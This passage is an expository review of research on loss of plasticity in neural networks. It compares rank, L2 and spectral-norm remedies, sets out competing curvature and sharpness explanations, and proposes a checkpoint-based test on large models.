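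In experiments on three image problems and a simulated walking robot, a penalty that raised only the features' effective rank failed to preserve plasticity in all four. An L2 penalty on the weights failed only on the ImageNet tasks, and the two penalties together worked in every case. A method that keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix near 1 failed only on CIFAR-100, but took about twice as long to train. These results are strong evidence that raising feature rank is not enough to preserve plasticity, but weaker evidence for the curvature explanation, because an L2 penalty also keeps weights small, which may help for other reasons. The L2 penalty adds the same amount to every eigenvalue of the total loss's Hessian, but this extra curvature only pulls weights toward zero and does not help the network fit new labels.

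Some of these results also conflict with those of Dohare and colleagues, who found that an L2 penalty preserved plasticity through at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks and that continual backpropagation succeeded on CIFAR-100. Prakash and colleagues report that both methods failed on those problems. Differences in set-up or tuning can evidently determine which method works.

Researchers also disagree about which property of the curvature matters. Lyle and colleagues (2023) emphasize excessive sharpness rather than missing directions. They found that gradient descent made the loss landscape for new targets sharper than random weight changes of the same size did. The most effective remedies they tested were those thought to smooth this landscape, such as layer normalization, which also improved scores across 57 Atari games. But sharpness cannot be the only cause. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement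 Learning* (2024) points out that resetting parts of a network works better than an optimizer designed to reduce sharpness, even though resets produce much higher curvature.

Most of this evidence comes from small networks. Lyle and colleagues widened convolutional networks until they filled a GPU's memory, which reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. A cheaper test would be to record feature rank, curvature and activation size at regular checkpoints of a single long run, then train copies of each checkpoint on new tasks. The most useful warning sign would be whichever measurement best predicts how well copies of later checkpoints learn, after accounting for how long the network had trained.
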